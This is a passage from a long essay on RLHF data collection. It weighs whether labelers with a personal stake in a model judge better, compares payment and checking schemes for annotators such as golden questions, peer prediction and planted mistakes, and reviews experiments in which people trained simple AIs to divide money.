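Labelers see both kinds of case. On the ibuprofen question, users and the developer both want a correct answer, so a labeler who uses the model has a reason to look it up. But suppose a user asks how to open a locked apartment door and says he lives there. A burglar would want a clear answer at least as much as a tenant would, so a labeler who sides with users has little reason to work out which is more likely to be asking.

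Prendergast's officials differ from the participants in the lawsuit experiment because the draft assumes that they honestly report whatever they find. Their bias affects only how hard they look. The model explains why an employer might want people who care about the outcome, but it leaves out the possibility that caring also distorts their judgment.

Employers also cannot count on the right people to apply. When officials' preferences are private and vary widely, the draft predicts that a job will attract the people the employer most wants and those it least wants, but not those in between. The least suitable applicants want the job because it lets them work against the employer's aims. A developer that asked for volunteers who cared strongly about a model's politics could have the same problem.

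### An illustration: one labeler or a hundred

Whether extra care is worth some bias depends on how many people's judgments the developer combines. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose labelers rate how risky an answer is, and there is a correct rating. A labeler's average squared error is then

error = bias² + variance

A rater's bias is how far her average rating is from the correct one. Her variance is how much her ratings scatter around that average.

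A disinterested labeler doesn't lean either way but reads carelessly, so she has a bias of 0, a variance of 4, and an error of 4. A labeler with a stake reads carefully but leans toward the answer she would like, so she has a bias of 1, a variance of 1, and an error of 2. A developer who can ask only one person should ask the labeler with a stake.

If the developer averages the ratings of n labelers who judge independently and have the same bias, the formula becomes

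error = bias² + variance / n

When a developer asks more people, careless mistakes largely cancel out because some ratings are too high and others too low, but a bias those people share does not shrink.

| Labelers | Error of one labeler | Error of the average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 4 | 0.04 |
| With a stake, all biased the same way | 2 | 1.01 |
| With a stake, half biased each way | 2 | 0.01 |

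With three labelers each, the disinterested group and the group with the same stake do equally well, and with more than three the disinterested group does better. Hiring 1,000 rather than 100 people with the same stake would reduce their error only from 1.01 to 1.001.

If half of the labelers with a stake have a bias of +1 and half have a bias of −1, the biases cancel and their greater care makes them the most accurate group. But the split has to be nearly even. If 59 lean one way and 41 the other, the average bias is 0.18 and the error is about 0.042, slightly higher than the disinterested group's.

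The lawsuit experiment had this balance, because each pair contained one motorcyclist and one driver. On average, the motorcyclists thought a fair settlement was $40,700 and the drivers thought it was $20,900. The midpoint, $30,800, is very close to the judge's award, though that is probably partly luck.

A developer can't assume that people's biases will balance in this way. Konow describes a survey that asked executives the same questions about fair business practices that other researchers had asked a random sample of people in Toronto and Vancouver. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and in every such case the executives were more favorable to the firm. On most questions the majority verdict was the same in both groups, so a developer who kept only that verdict would often not notice the bias. A reward model trained on every vote would learn the bias,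 because the size of the majority affects the scores.

RLHF usually resembles the case of 100 labelers more than the case of one. Even if only one person judges each pair of answers, the reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs, so many careless mistakes cancel out while a shared bias remains. That favors disinterested labelers. Three people drafting a constitution can't rely on averaging to cancel out their mistakes, so their care matters more. Bias matters least with red-teamers, because the developer can check whether a reported fault is real.

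In Konow's experiment, a stake increased variance, contrary to the illustration's assumption. When an equal split was fair, the standard deviation of the shares was about 20 percentage points among people with a stake and 6 among spectators. Everyone could see what an equal split was, but some people were greedier than others. On easy questions, then, a stake may increase both bias and variance. The illustration also doesn't apply when the developer wants to know what labelers prefer, because there is then no outside correct rating.

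### The trouble with outsiders

A disinterested labeler may also know too little. Konow's spectators had all the information they needed to divide the money fairly, but healthy labelers may not know about the ibuprofen risk. If 100 of them all underrate it by 1, averaging doesn't remove that shared mistake. Their average has an error of 1 + 4/100, or 1.04, which is slightly worse than that of the group with a stake.

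Indifference can also do more damage than the illustration suggests, because random clicks between two answers shrink the measured preference. In the earlier example, 73% of labelers prefer answer A. If 40% of labelers instead click at random, only about 64% choose A, and the reward gap falls from about 0.99 to about 0.57. The reward model still ranks A first, but it underestimates how much better A is, and hiring more labelers of the same kind won't correct that.

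Paid labelers aren't really disinterested either, since they want to keep getting work. Konow's spectators received the same fee whatever they decided and had no employer to please, so expert witnesses are a closer comparison. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, describes research in which psychological experts assessed criminal defendants from the same case facts. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defense had.

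Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, describes how officials may give clients what they want just to avoid a complaint. A labeler may likewise choose whichever answer a reviewer is least likely to question. That is roughly what the developer is paying for if it wants labelers to apply its own preferences. But if it wants medical facts or the public's opinion, the wish to please biases the answers, and labelers working for the same vendor are likely to share that bias.

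Hiding information can help with some of this. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) gives the examples of orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen and journals that use double-blind review. A developer could similarly hide which company's model wrote each answer, but labelers would still know that someone was going to check their work.

Impartial people don't all judge alike. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, compared three ways of making people impartial about how to distribute money. "Ideal observers", who had no stake and did not know their own position in society, proposed significantly more equal distributions than "impartial spectators" did, and more equal ones than people choosing behind a veil of ignorance. A developer that wants disinterested feedback would have to decide which kind of impartiality to use.

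It may be possible to reduce the bias without removing the stake. In the lawsuit experiments, neither warning people about self-serving bias nor having them write an essay for the other side reduced it. But when Babcock and colleagues asked MBA students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, the average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who made no list. Relevant information may also help. In *The Moral High Ground*, an experiment on real policy issues, such information reduced the bias of people with a stake to insignificance.

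Listing one's own weaknesses is close to what Smith had in mind. His spectator was an imagined judge that people should consult, and Konow thinks we should generally use it that way instead of handing decisions to outsiders. Smith admitted that strong selfish passions can sway even this imagined judge.

A developer could ask the patient on blood thinners to write down the best argument against the answer she prefers before she clicks. Nobody seems to have tested this on labelers. It would add a minute or two to every question, so the developer would probably have to pay her for the extra time.

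## The case for paying people to judge carefully instead

It takes time to read two answers properly and to argue against your own answer. A third view is that a stake in the model is far too small to make anyone spend that time, and that developers should instead pay labelers according to how well they judge.

### Twenty cents for four hours

A labeler who considers only her own gain will take care if

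influence × personal benefit > cost of care

Suppose 1,000 labelers train a model that will be worth $200 more to each of them if they all work carefully. If the benefit grows in proportion to the number of careful labelers, one labeler's care makes the model worth 20 cents more to her. If she judges 500 comparisons and careful reading adds 30 seconds to each, she spends an extra four hours and ten minutes to gain that 20 cents. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $62.50.

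Yet all 1,000 would be better off if everyone took care, since each would gain $200 for $62.50 worth of time. One labeler's care is worth 20 cents to each of the 1,000, but she receives only her own 20 cents. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Giving her a stake doesn't solve it, because the stake doesn't increase her influence. In this example, a well-trained model would have to be worth $62,500 more to her than a carelessly trained one for her care to pay off.

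People who care about strangers have a much stronger reason to work carefully. If a million people use the model and each gains $200 from careful training, one labeler's care is worth $200,000 to them in total. To have reason to take that care, she would only need to value a stranger's dollar at about a thirtieth of a cent. But she would work carefully even if she never used the model, so this is a weak argument for giving her a stake.

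A financial stake has the same problem. If every labeler gets a $200 bonus when the model turns out well, being careful still earns each labeler only about 20 cents. The developer also can't simply pay each labeler for her own effect on the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes judging individual labelers by the final model's performance as nearly impossible, because developers mix each person's labels with other people's and with AI-generated data.

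### Clicking to express a view

Voters are in a similar position. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a voter has little self-interested reason to study the candidates. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that people vote largely to express what they stand for, much as fans cheer for a team without expecting to change the score.

If labelers behave like this, a stake may not even get them to report what they want from the model. Suppose a blunt assistant would be worth $10 more to a labeler than a gentle one, but she likes to think of herself as someone who prefers gentleness. If she were choosing an assistant only for herself, the gentle one would cost her $10. As one of 1,000 labelers, she can click on the gentle answers at a cost of one cent. If everyone does the same, they will all get the assistant they like less.

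On the other hand, some people express themselves by doing a job well, and they may read carefully even if they gain nothing from it. People can also react to a stake when they have little influence, as the legislators with draft-age sons did. An experiment in which people's choices trained an AI has tested the effect of pivotality directly.

### Checking the work

Paying labelers to judge carefully avoids the problem of dilution, because each labeler keeps the whole reward for her own care. But the developer has to find out whether she was careful.

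A common method is to hide test questions, whose answers the developer already knows, among the ordinary ones. Suppose the developer hides 20 among the 500 comparisons and pays a $100 bonus to anyone who gets at least 18 right. A careful labeler who gets them all right earns $100 for $62.50 worth of time. Someone who clicks at random has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of earning the bonus.

The labeler can do slightly better than this by clicking at random on 5% of the comparisons, which saves about $3 worth of her time and still leaves her a 99% chance of the bonus. Clicking at random on 20% would save $12.50 but cut her chance to 68%, so she would lose more in expected bonus than she saved.

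*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a general problem with bonuses. As the test becomes more accurate, labelers can safely aim closer to the pass mark, so adding test questions helps less than you would expect from ordinary statistics.

They also argue that test questions need near-certain answers and should look like ordinary questions. To find them, they suggest picking the comparisons where an existing reward model is most confident. In the top tenth of comparisons by confidence, the model's choices matched people's more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. Experts could then remove any bad questions.

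An experiment with 90 annotators compared disguised test questions with obvious ones that contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The gap in accuracy on the rest of the work between annotators who passed every test question and those who failed at least one was larger with the disguised questions. This suggests that disguised questions are better at identifying careful people, but it doesn't show that they make anyone more careful.

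Most comparisons have no certain answer, so an expert might check a labeler's ordinary work instead. But careful people often disagree. If 60% of careful people prefer answer A, a careful labeler and a careful expert will agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A labeler who clicks at random will agree with the expert 50% of the time, so it would take a huge number of checks to tell the two labelers apart. If 95% of careful people prefer A, the careful labeler and the expert will agree 90.5% of the time, and a couple of dozen checks would usually be enough.

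*How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that on three of four real datasets, an expert would have to check at least 100 to 500 answers per labeler to assess her reliably. If each labeler produces 1,000 answers a week, the company might as well hire the experts to do the labeling.

The paper proposes asking labelers some of the same questions twice. In its model, a labeler gives the same answer both times with probability

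P(same answer) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

Here η is the share of questions a labeler judges carefully, and δ accounts for careful labelers sometimes changing their minds. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful labeler repeats her answer 99% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of questions repeats it 89% of the time, and one who clicks at random repeats it 50% of the time. These figures are the same for close questions and easy ones, which is the method's main advantage over expert checks.

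The formula assumes that careless people click at random, which seems to overstate how well this method works. A labeler who always picks the longer answer without reading it would be perfectly consistent. A careful labeler might still be inconsistent if she has no settled opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often don't. Consistency checks can't detect bias either, since a patient who hopes she can take ibuprofen will probably still hope so the second time.

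### From a score to a payment

A company that has scored its labelers still has to decide how to pay them. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for reaching a pass mark with pay that rises steadily with the score. Their benchmark is an ideal company that can see exactly how careful each labeler is.

Real companies do worse than this because careful labelers sometimes score badly by chance. Labelers who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that possibility. More checks make bad luck less likely, but how much this helps depends on the contract. With n checks, the company's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to

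1/n with pay that rises steadily

1/√(n log n) with a bonus

Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus. If each check provides twice as much information about a labeler's care, steadily rising pay needs only half as many checks for the same result. These results come from theory and simulations, so real labelers might respond differently, for example because they find a bonus easier to understand.

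A newer problem is that labelers often start from an AI's suggestion. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying them for accuracy becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI improves.

Suppose a labeler can catch every mistake by spending 30 seconds on each suggestion, and that time is worth 12.5 cents to her. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking changes her final answer only one time in ten, so the developer must pay $1.25 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the developer must pay $12.50, and a labeler who never checks still collects 99% of the money. Yin and colleagues prove that this cost grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, under any scheme that pays only for correct answers, including schemes that use ordinary test questions.

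The proposed solution is for the developer to plant mistakes in a small share of the AI's suggestions, on questions where the developer knows the right answer, and to pay the labeler a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5% of suggestions contain a planted mistake and the bonus is $3, a careful labeler earns an average of 15 cents per question, no matter how good the AI is. Over 500 comparisons, she would earn about $75 for $62.50 worth of time, compared with 20 cents from her stake in the model.

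This only works if labelers can't tell the planted mistakes from real ones. A developer could reuse real mistakes that people caught in the past, but a very good AI makes few mistakes to reuse.

### Paying for agreement

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can use peer prediction, a family of methods that score labelers by comparing their answers with each other's. Just paying people to agree wouldn't work, because they could all choose the first answer every time.

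A common version therefore pays only for agreement beyond what chance would produce. The developer measures how often two labelers agree on the same question, then how often one labeler's answer matches the other's answer to a different question, where any agreement must come from luck or habit. The score is the first rate minus the second. The figures in the table are invented and assume that the better answer is equally likely to appear in each position, as is the longer one.

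| What both labelers do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always click the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always click the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 50 |

If the other labeler reads carefully, reading carefully is a good way to earn a high score. But the usual guarantee is only that honesty is a labeler's best strategy when the other labeler is honest, and the last row shows that two labelers who both choose the longer answer can score even higher without reading anything.

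Even this guarantee depends on how the developer turns scores into pay. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that honest answers normally give the highest average score, which is what matters if pay rises steadily with the score. But if the developer pays a bonus for passing a high cutoff, a labeler may prefer a strategy with a lower average score and a better chance of a very high one. They found that no existing method removed this incentive without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

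The standard theory also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to train language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that it isn't needed when the pool of participants is large and diverse. A vendor that recruits all its labelers from similar backgrounds may not have such a pool.

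### What money does to effort and accuracy

Whether money improves people's work depends a lot on how they earn it. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts asked people online to put shuffled traffic-camera photos back in order. Those who earned more per task did more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than anyone else. Workers earned a fixed amount per task regardless of quality, although the Penn Gazette describes the payment as a bonus for accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence against simply raising labelers' wages, but not against paying them for good judgments.

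Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested payment for quality on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Workers earned 50 cents to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Some were offered another $1 for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found, and they found an average of 1.3 more typos than workers offered no bonus. Giving everyone the extra $1 worked just as well, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

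Higher pay without conditions improved quality, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers tried harder when they had more to lose because they feared the employer would reject bad work. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. Labelers who can lose their jobs for bad work may already have a similar incentive.

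A bonus has to be large enough to notice. Five cents made little or no difference to the proofreaders. If a labeler treats the benefit of using a better model like a payment, 20 cents for four hours seems unlikely to do much. But *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither effort nor quality. Its smallest bonus was 4 cents on a 1-cent task, so Ho and colleagues think even that may have been enough to get people's best work.

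Bonuses also help only when effort helps. On two other tasks, reading handwriting and transcribing heavily accented speech, people who spent longer did no better, and bonuses had little or no effect. The handwriting was easy, and people averaged about 95% accuracy even without a bonus. Accuracy on the speech was only about 75%, which left room to improve, but trying harder apparently didn't help people make out the words. A bonus might therefore get a labeler to look up a drug interaction but not help her tell which of two poems is better. Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better work.

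Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger payments on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They randomly offered students $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger amount, more than a typical student's monthly income, made them spend about 40% more time on the questions, but accuracy clearly improved on only one of six tasks.

That task used questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. The larger payment raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 48%. It made no clear difference on harder questions, such as estimating the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Experts had expected the larger payment to improve performance by about 25%.

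This is evidence against relying on either pay or personal stakes. Presenting the question differently seems to have helped more than multiplying the payment by 100. On the cancer question and a similar one about car accidents, 11% of answers were approximately correct when the question gave percentages, compared with 26% when it gave numbers of people and a diagram. Developers could similarly make the information they give labelers easier to understand.

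### When nobody agrees on the answer

The strongest objection to paying for quality is that someone has to define quality. On a disputed question, the developer may end up paying people to conform.

Suppose a reward model assigns a very high probability to "see a doctor" being the better answer to the ibuprofen question. The developer uses that question as a test, and the patient on blood thinners loses her bonus for choosing the more informative answer. Disguising test questions makes the problem worse, because she has to treat every question as a possible test and may start guessing what the developer wants even when it wants her own opinion.

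*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check how carefully unpaid users judge. The method shows them answers from a stronger and a weaker model and gives more weight to users who prefer the stronger model's answers. But a user with a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answer looks careless under this method.

Paying for agreement puts similar pressure on people with unusual knowledge. If nine healthy labelers overlook the risk of bleeding, the patient earns more by ignoring it. Paying for agreement would also make opinion look more united than it is.

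Some schemes can reward unpopular answers. In the "Bayesian Truth Serum", people predict how others will answer, and they earn more for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If people expect 2% to choose answer A but 10% do, A earns a high score even though 90% chose B. The patient would benefit if enough other labelers knew what she knows.

Horton, Chen and Shaw tested this method on Mechanical Turk in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. It was one of the two most successful schemes, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). The other penalized workers who disagreed with their peers. Each raised the average number of correct answers from 2.08 to almost 2.6. The questions had correct answers, so the experiment supports using other people's answers to improve accuracy,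 but it doesn't show that penalizing disagreement would be harmless on questions of taste.

### What a stake could still add

A developer can pay only for qualities it knows how to score. Paying labelers for correct answers to test questions about drug interactions gives them no reason to mention that the assistant talks down to older patients. Someone who will have to use the assistant might mention it anyway, because writing one sentence takes much less time than carefully reading 500 comparisons. If nobody else has noticed the problem, her comment could have far more influence than one more comparison.

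A stake also becomes stronger when fewer people share the influence. Three people might draft a constitution that would be worth $200 more to each of them if they all took care. Each one's care is then worth about $67 to her, just above the $62.50 value of four hours' work. Paying for care is also harder here, because a constitution has no answer key.

The dilution would disappear if a developer trained a separate version of the assistant for each user on that user's feedback alone. A user would then get the full $200 benefit of judging carefully, and nobody would have to pay her or check whether her preferences matched anyone else's. But she could still be wrong about ibuprofen, so the developer would need another source for the medical facts.

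## Experiments in which people trained an AI they would later face

Someone who trained an assistant only on her own feedback would have a large stake in it and full control over what it learned. Two research teams have put people in roughly that position, using simple AIs that learn how to divide money. Their experiments are the most direct evidence of how a stake affects training data, because the researchers controlled who would face the AI afterwards.

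### Turning down money to teach an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, a standard experiment on fairness. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum because they find them unfair, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

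In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds online as responders. In each round, a proposer offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers told about half of the players that their answers would train an AI they would face in a second session within a few weeks. In every round, these players saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder that the AI was learning from them. The other players heard nothing about training.

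Players who were training the AI rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than other players did (p = 0.01). Both groups treated fair offers about the same.

Self-interest could explain this. An AI that learned that players reject low offers might make higher ones in the second session, when the promised pay was better. The researchers paid players 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round of the first session and promised 15% in the second. Rejecting every unfair offer therefore cost a player about 5 cents on average, while an offer of $5 instead of $2 in the second session could bring her an extra 45 cents.

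To test this explanation, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with three groups. A control group of 101 people again heard nothing about training. Another 127 people trained an AI that they would face themselves, and 107 trained an AI that only other people would face. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, even though rejecting an offer meant giving up money. The two training groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.69).

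The stake may still have had an effect, but probably no more than half as large as the effect of simply knowing that an AI was learning. The published test statistics imply that each training group differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and that the two training groups differed from each other by about 0.05. With groups of this size, the true difference between the training groups could be as large as 0.3.

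It is less clear why people made an effort to train an AI that strangers would face. Treiman and colleagues think these players wanted the AI to be fair, but suggest that some may have hoped strangers would do the same for them. Only the training groups saw the webcam, so some of their players may also have behaved differently because they felt watched. That would weaken the comparison with the control group but not the one between the two training groups. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool adds that the players "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

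Fairness also cost the players little money, so they could express what they believed in, like voters who take a stand because one vote won't decide the election. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if the computer happened to choose that round, and nothing otherwise. Other researchers have found that people accept unfair offers more often when the sums are larger.

### Later experiments by the same team

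A better test of self-interest is to let people profit from teaching an AI to accept unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) did this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having players train an AI to respond to proposals rather than make them. Some players would later make proposals to the AI they had trained. They had no financial reason to reject unfair offers during training, because accepting earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. If the AI learned to accept $2 out of $10, for example, they could keep $8.

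Players in all three experiments still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the players relied on intuition instead of working out what would pay. This is stronger evidence against self-interest as a motive than the equal rejection rates in the 2023 experiment, because fairness and self-interest required opposite answers in these experiments. The result also suggests that a labeler who knows she will use a model won't necessarily work out which answers would serve her best.

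The basic finding has held up in the team's own studies. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behavior to train a fair AI, whether or not they could benefit from it themselves. The researchers then invited players back and told them that no AI would learn from their answers this time. Those who had trained an AI kept up their changed behavior. The researchers attribute this to habit, though some people may have wanted to stay consistent. Either way, a labeler's experience on one project could affect her answers on the next.

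Whether people change their behavior seems to depend on how much attention they pay to the training. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some players choose whether an AI could learn from their answers and whether to read how it would use them. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation worked about as well as a short one.

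The people who read the explanation had chosen to do so, and they may have cared more about fairness in the first place. Still, the result suggests that a developer may not improve feedback just by adding a sentence to the contract saying that labelers will have to use the model. Labelers who skim past it may work exactly as they did before.

People who do pay attention may teach an AI to behave badly rather than fairly. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites a 2026 preprint by Treiman, Ho and Kool about people who favor their own group when they train an AI.

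### Thirty choices and a thirty-first

In another set of experiments, the people training the AI could make unfair decisions themselves, unlike the ultimatum game players, who received unfair offers. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, studied 161 students in Frankfurt who acted as "dictators", the economists' term for people who decide alone how to divide money. Each was paired with a receiver, who had no say.

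Each student first earned points worth €12 by searching grids of zeros and ones for a particular sequence. The dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with the receiver. One option, which the researchers call selfish, always gave the dictator at least as much as the other option did. An algorithm learned from these 30 choices and made a 31st on the dictator's behalf. The pair received the money from the algorithm's choice and from one of the dictator's own choices, drawn at random.

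Every dictator, even in the baseline group, therefore had a stake in the algorithm, and no one else's choices affected what it did for her pair. She had good reason to take the training seriously because the algorithm learned from her choices. It correctly predicted about 82% of the dictators' choices in data it had not seen.

The other four groups differed from the baseline group in who else the algorithm would affect and how it would affect the dictator herself:

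- In one group, the dictator's choices also helped to train an algorithm for a future pair of students, but she got none of the money it divided.
- In another, she also received half of whatever that algorithm gave the future dictator, so she had a further stake in the same role.
- In a third, a 50% chance decided whether she got half of the future dictator's money or half of the future receiver's.
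- In the last, there was no future pair, but there was a 50% chance that she and her own receiver would swap the money from the algorithm's choice.

The table shows how often dictators chose the selfish option. The second percentage column covers only choices where one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver.

| Group | Selfish, all choices | Selfish, when interests conflicted | Seconds per choice |
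|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.3% | 66.0% | 11.4 |
| Future pair, no share of its money | 71.1% | 68.3% | 11.9 |
| Future pair, certain role | 73.0% | 73.0% | 9.9 |
| Future pair, uncertain role | 58.7% | 48.4% | 13.9 |
| No future pair, uncertain role | 63.9% | 58.2% | 12.3 |

Dictators who learned that their choices would affect a future pair behaved no differently from the baseline group. Giving them a share of the future dictator's money made no significant difference either. But when they didn't know whether they would share the dictator's money or the receiver's, they became much less selfish.

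Dictators also didn't deliberate longer when their stake was certain. Those whose role in the future pair was uncertain took 41% longer over each choice than those whose role was certain, or 59% longer excluding the three seconds everyone had to wait. Much of this gap arose because the group whose role was certain was unusually fast. Dictators whose role was uncertain took only 21% longer than the baseline group.

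Klockmann and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and time is an imperfect measure of care. A dictator who considers only her own payoff can choose quickly without making a mistake, while one who might receive either payoff has to consider both. Still, the result does not support the idea that people who have more to gain from an AI will automatically train it more carefully.

### What the possible swap did to the incentives

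The possible swap also gave dictators a financial reason to be generous. A dictator who might end up with the receiver's money stands to gain from an algorithm that treats receivers well, even if she cares only about herself.

To see how much it is worth, let D be what an option gives the dictator and R what it gives the receiver. For a dictator with a future pair and an uncertain role, Klockmann and colleagues write the expected payoff as

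2D + ¼(D + R) = 2.25D + 0.25R

The 2D is her two payments from her own pair, in which she is always the dictator. The rest is her half share of the future money, which is equally likely to come from the dictator's side or the receiver's. The receiver's money has 10% of the total weight, so a dictator who cared only about her own earnings would give up €1 only if the receiver gained more than €9.

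With no future pair, the swap affects a larger part of her earnings:

D + ½(D + R) = 1.5D + 0.5R

The receiver's money now has 25% of the weight, so it pays to give up €1 if the receiver gains more than €3.

Klockmann and colleagues think that something besides money influenced the dictators, mainly because the dictators were, if anything, less selfish when generosity was less likely to pay. The researchers calculate that purely selfish people would choose the selfish option 80% of the time with a future pair and 70% of the time without one. Real dictators chose it 59% of the time with a future pair and 64% of the time without one.

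That comparison is fairly weak evidence. The five-point difference could easily be luck (p = 0.08), and the ten-point difference in choices where interests conflicted is only a little more convincing (p = 0.04). After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the ten-point difference was significant only at a lenient 10% level, and the five-point difference was not significant at all. The much larger gap between certain and uncertain roles in the future pair remained significant after the correction.

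The researchers also argue from that larger gap. They estimated how much weight the average dictator gave to the receiver's money, on a scale where 0 means no weight and 0.5 means as much as she gave her own. The possible swap alone should raise this weight by about 0.1.

| Dictator's position | Weight with a certain role | Weight with an uncertain role | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer than the receiver | −0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
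| Richer than the receiver | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Both increases are larger than 0.1, but judging by the published margins of error, only the first is clearly so. So the best evidence for a motive beyond money comes from choices in which the dictator was already worse off than the receiver.

Klockmann and colleagues suggest that uncertainty made people set aside their immediate interests and look at the division from both sides, as philosophers hope people will behind a veil of ignorance. Another possible explanation they consider is that anxious people overestimated their chance of getting the smaller payment, but they think this less likely because the dictator was sometimes the poorer of the two and would have gained from a swap. Their calculation assumes that people care only about average earnings, but someone who dislikes risk might choose more equal divisions as insurance.

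A developer that wants a model to treat both sides of a dispute fairly may not need to know which explanation is right, because training data from people protecting themselves could be as useful as data from people who have become more considerate. But the developer would have to make labelers actually uncertain about which side they will be on, and most already have a rough idea from their own circumstances.

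### Sharing the training with other people

In both of Klockmann and colleagues' studies, the baseline dictator was the only person training the algorithm that decided for her pair, whereas a labeler shares the training with thousands of others. In *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval examined how sharing the training affects people's choices. The figures below come from their 2022 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*.

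In the experiment, 127 dictators made the same 30 choices as before. The researchers varied how much of the algorithm's training data came from each dictator and whose money the algorithm then divided.

| Who trained the algorithm | Whose money it divided | Selfish, all choices | Selfish, when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | Her own pair's | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator alone | Another pair's | 70.9% | 68.5% |
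| The dictator and one other | Both their pairs' | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator and 99 others | Her own pair's | 79.2% | 80.3% |

People who shared the training with others were more selfish than people who trained the algorithm alone for their own pair. The difference was significant whether they shared the training with one other person (p = 0.045) or with 99 others (p = 0.025).

Klockmann and colleagues conclude that sharing the training made people feel less responsible for what the algorithm did, and that this gave them an excuse to be selfish. Money doesn't seem to explain the result. Dictators who supplied only 1% of the data could hardly influence their payment from the algorithm, so they might have taken more in their own 30 choices to make up for it. But dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair had no influence on their own payment from an algorithm, and they were no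 more selfish than the baseline group.

The size of the effect also fits this explanation. Adding one other person left the dictator with half of the influence, and adding 99 left her with a hundredth, yet the two groups were almost equally selfish. People who were calculating their influence should have reacted much more strongly to the addition of 99 people. Sharing the blame with one other person seems to have been enough to make dictators more selfish.

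This experiment can't rule out that a personal stake matters, even though the percentages for training for oneself and training for strangers were close. The groups had only 34 and 30 dictators, and the published margins of error allow for a real difference of up to about eight percentage points either way, which is nearly as large as the effect of sharing the training with 99 others.

A cleaner test of responsibility compares the people who trained alone for strangers with those who shared the training with 99 others, because neither group could do much about its own payment from an algorithm. Those who shared the training were about eight points more selfish (p = 0.03, by a rough calculation from the published figures).

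The researchers also asked dictators to predict the choices of the algorithm that would decide for them. Dictators who still had a substantial influence on other people's payments tended to be more selfish if they expected others to be selfish. Among those who supplied only 1% of the data, there was no significant link. The researchers suggest that people without influence don't need other people's selfishness as an excuse. The link may also arise because selfish people assume that others are like them.

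### Stake, responsibility and uncertainty about one's role

The two teams' results seem to conflict on whether people care what an AI will do to strangers. In Treiman and colleagues' experiment, players became fairer when they learned they were training an AI for other people. In Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, dictators didn't change their behavior when they learned that a future pair would be affected.

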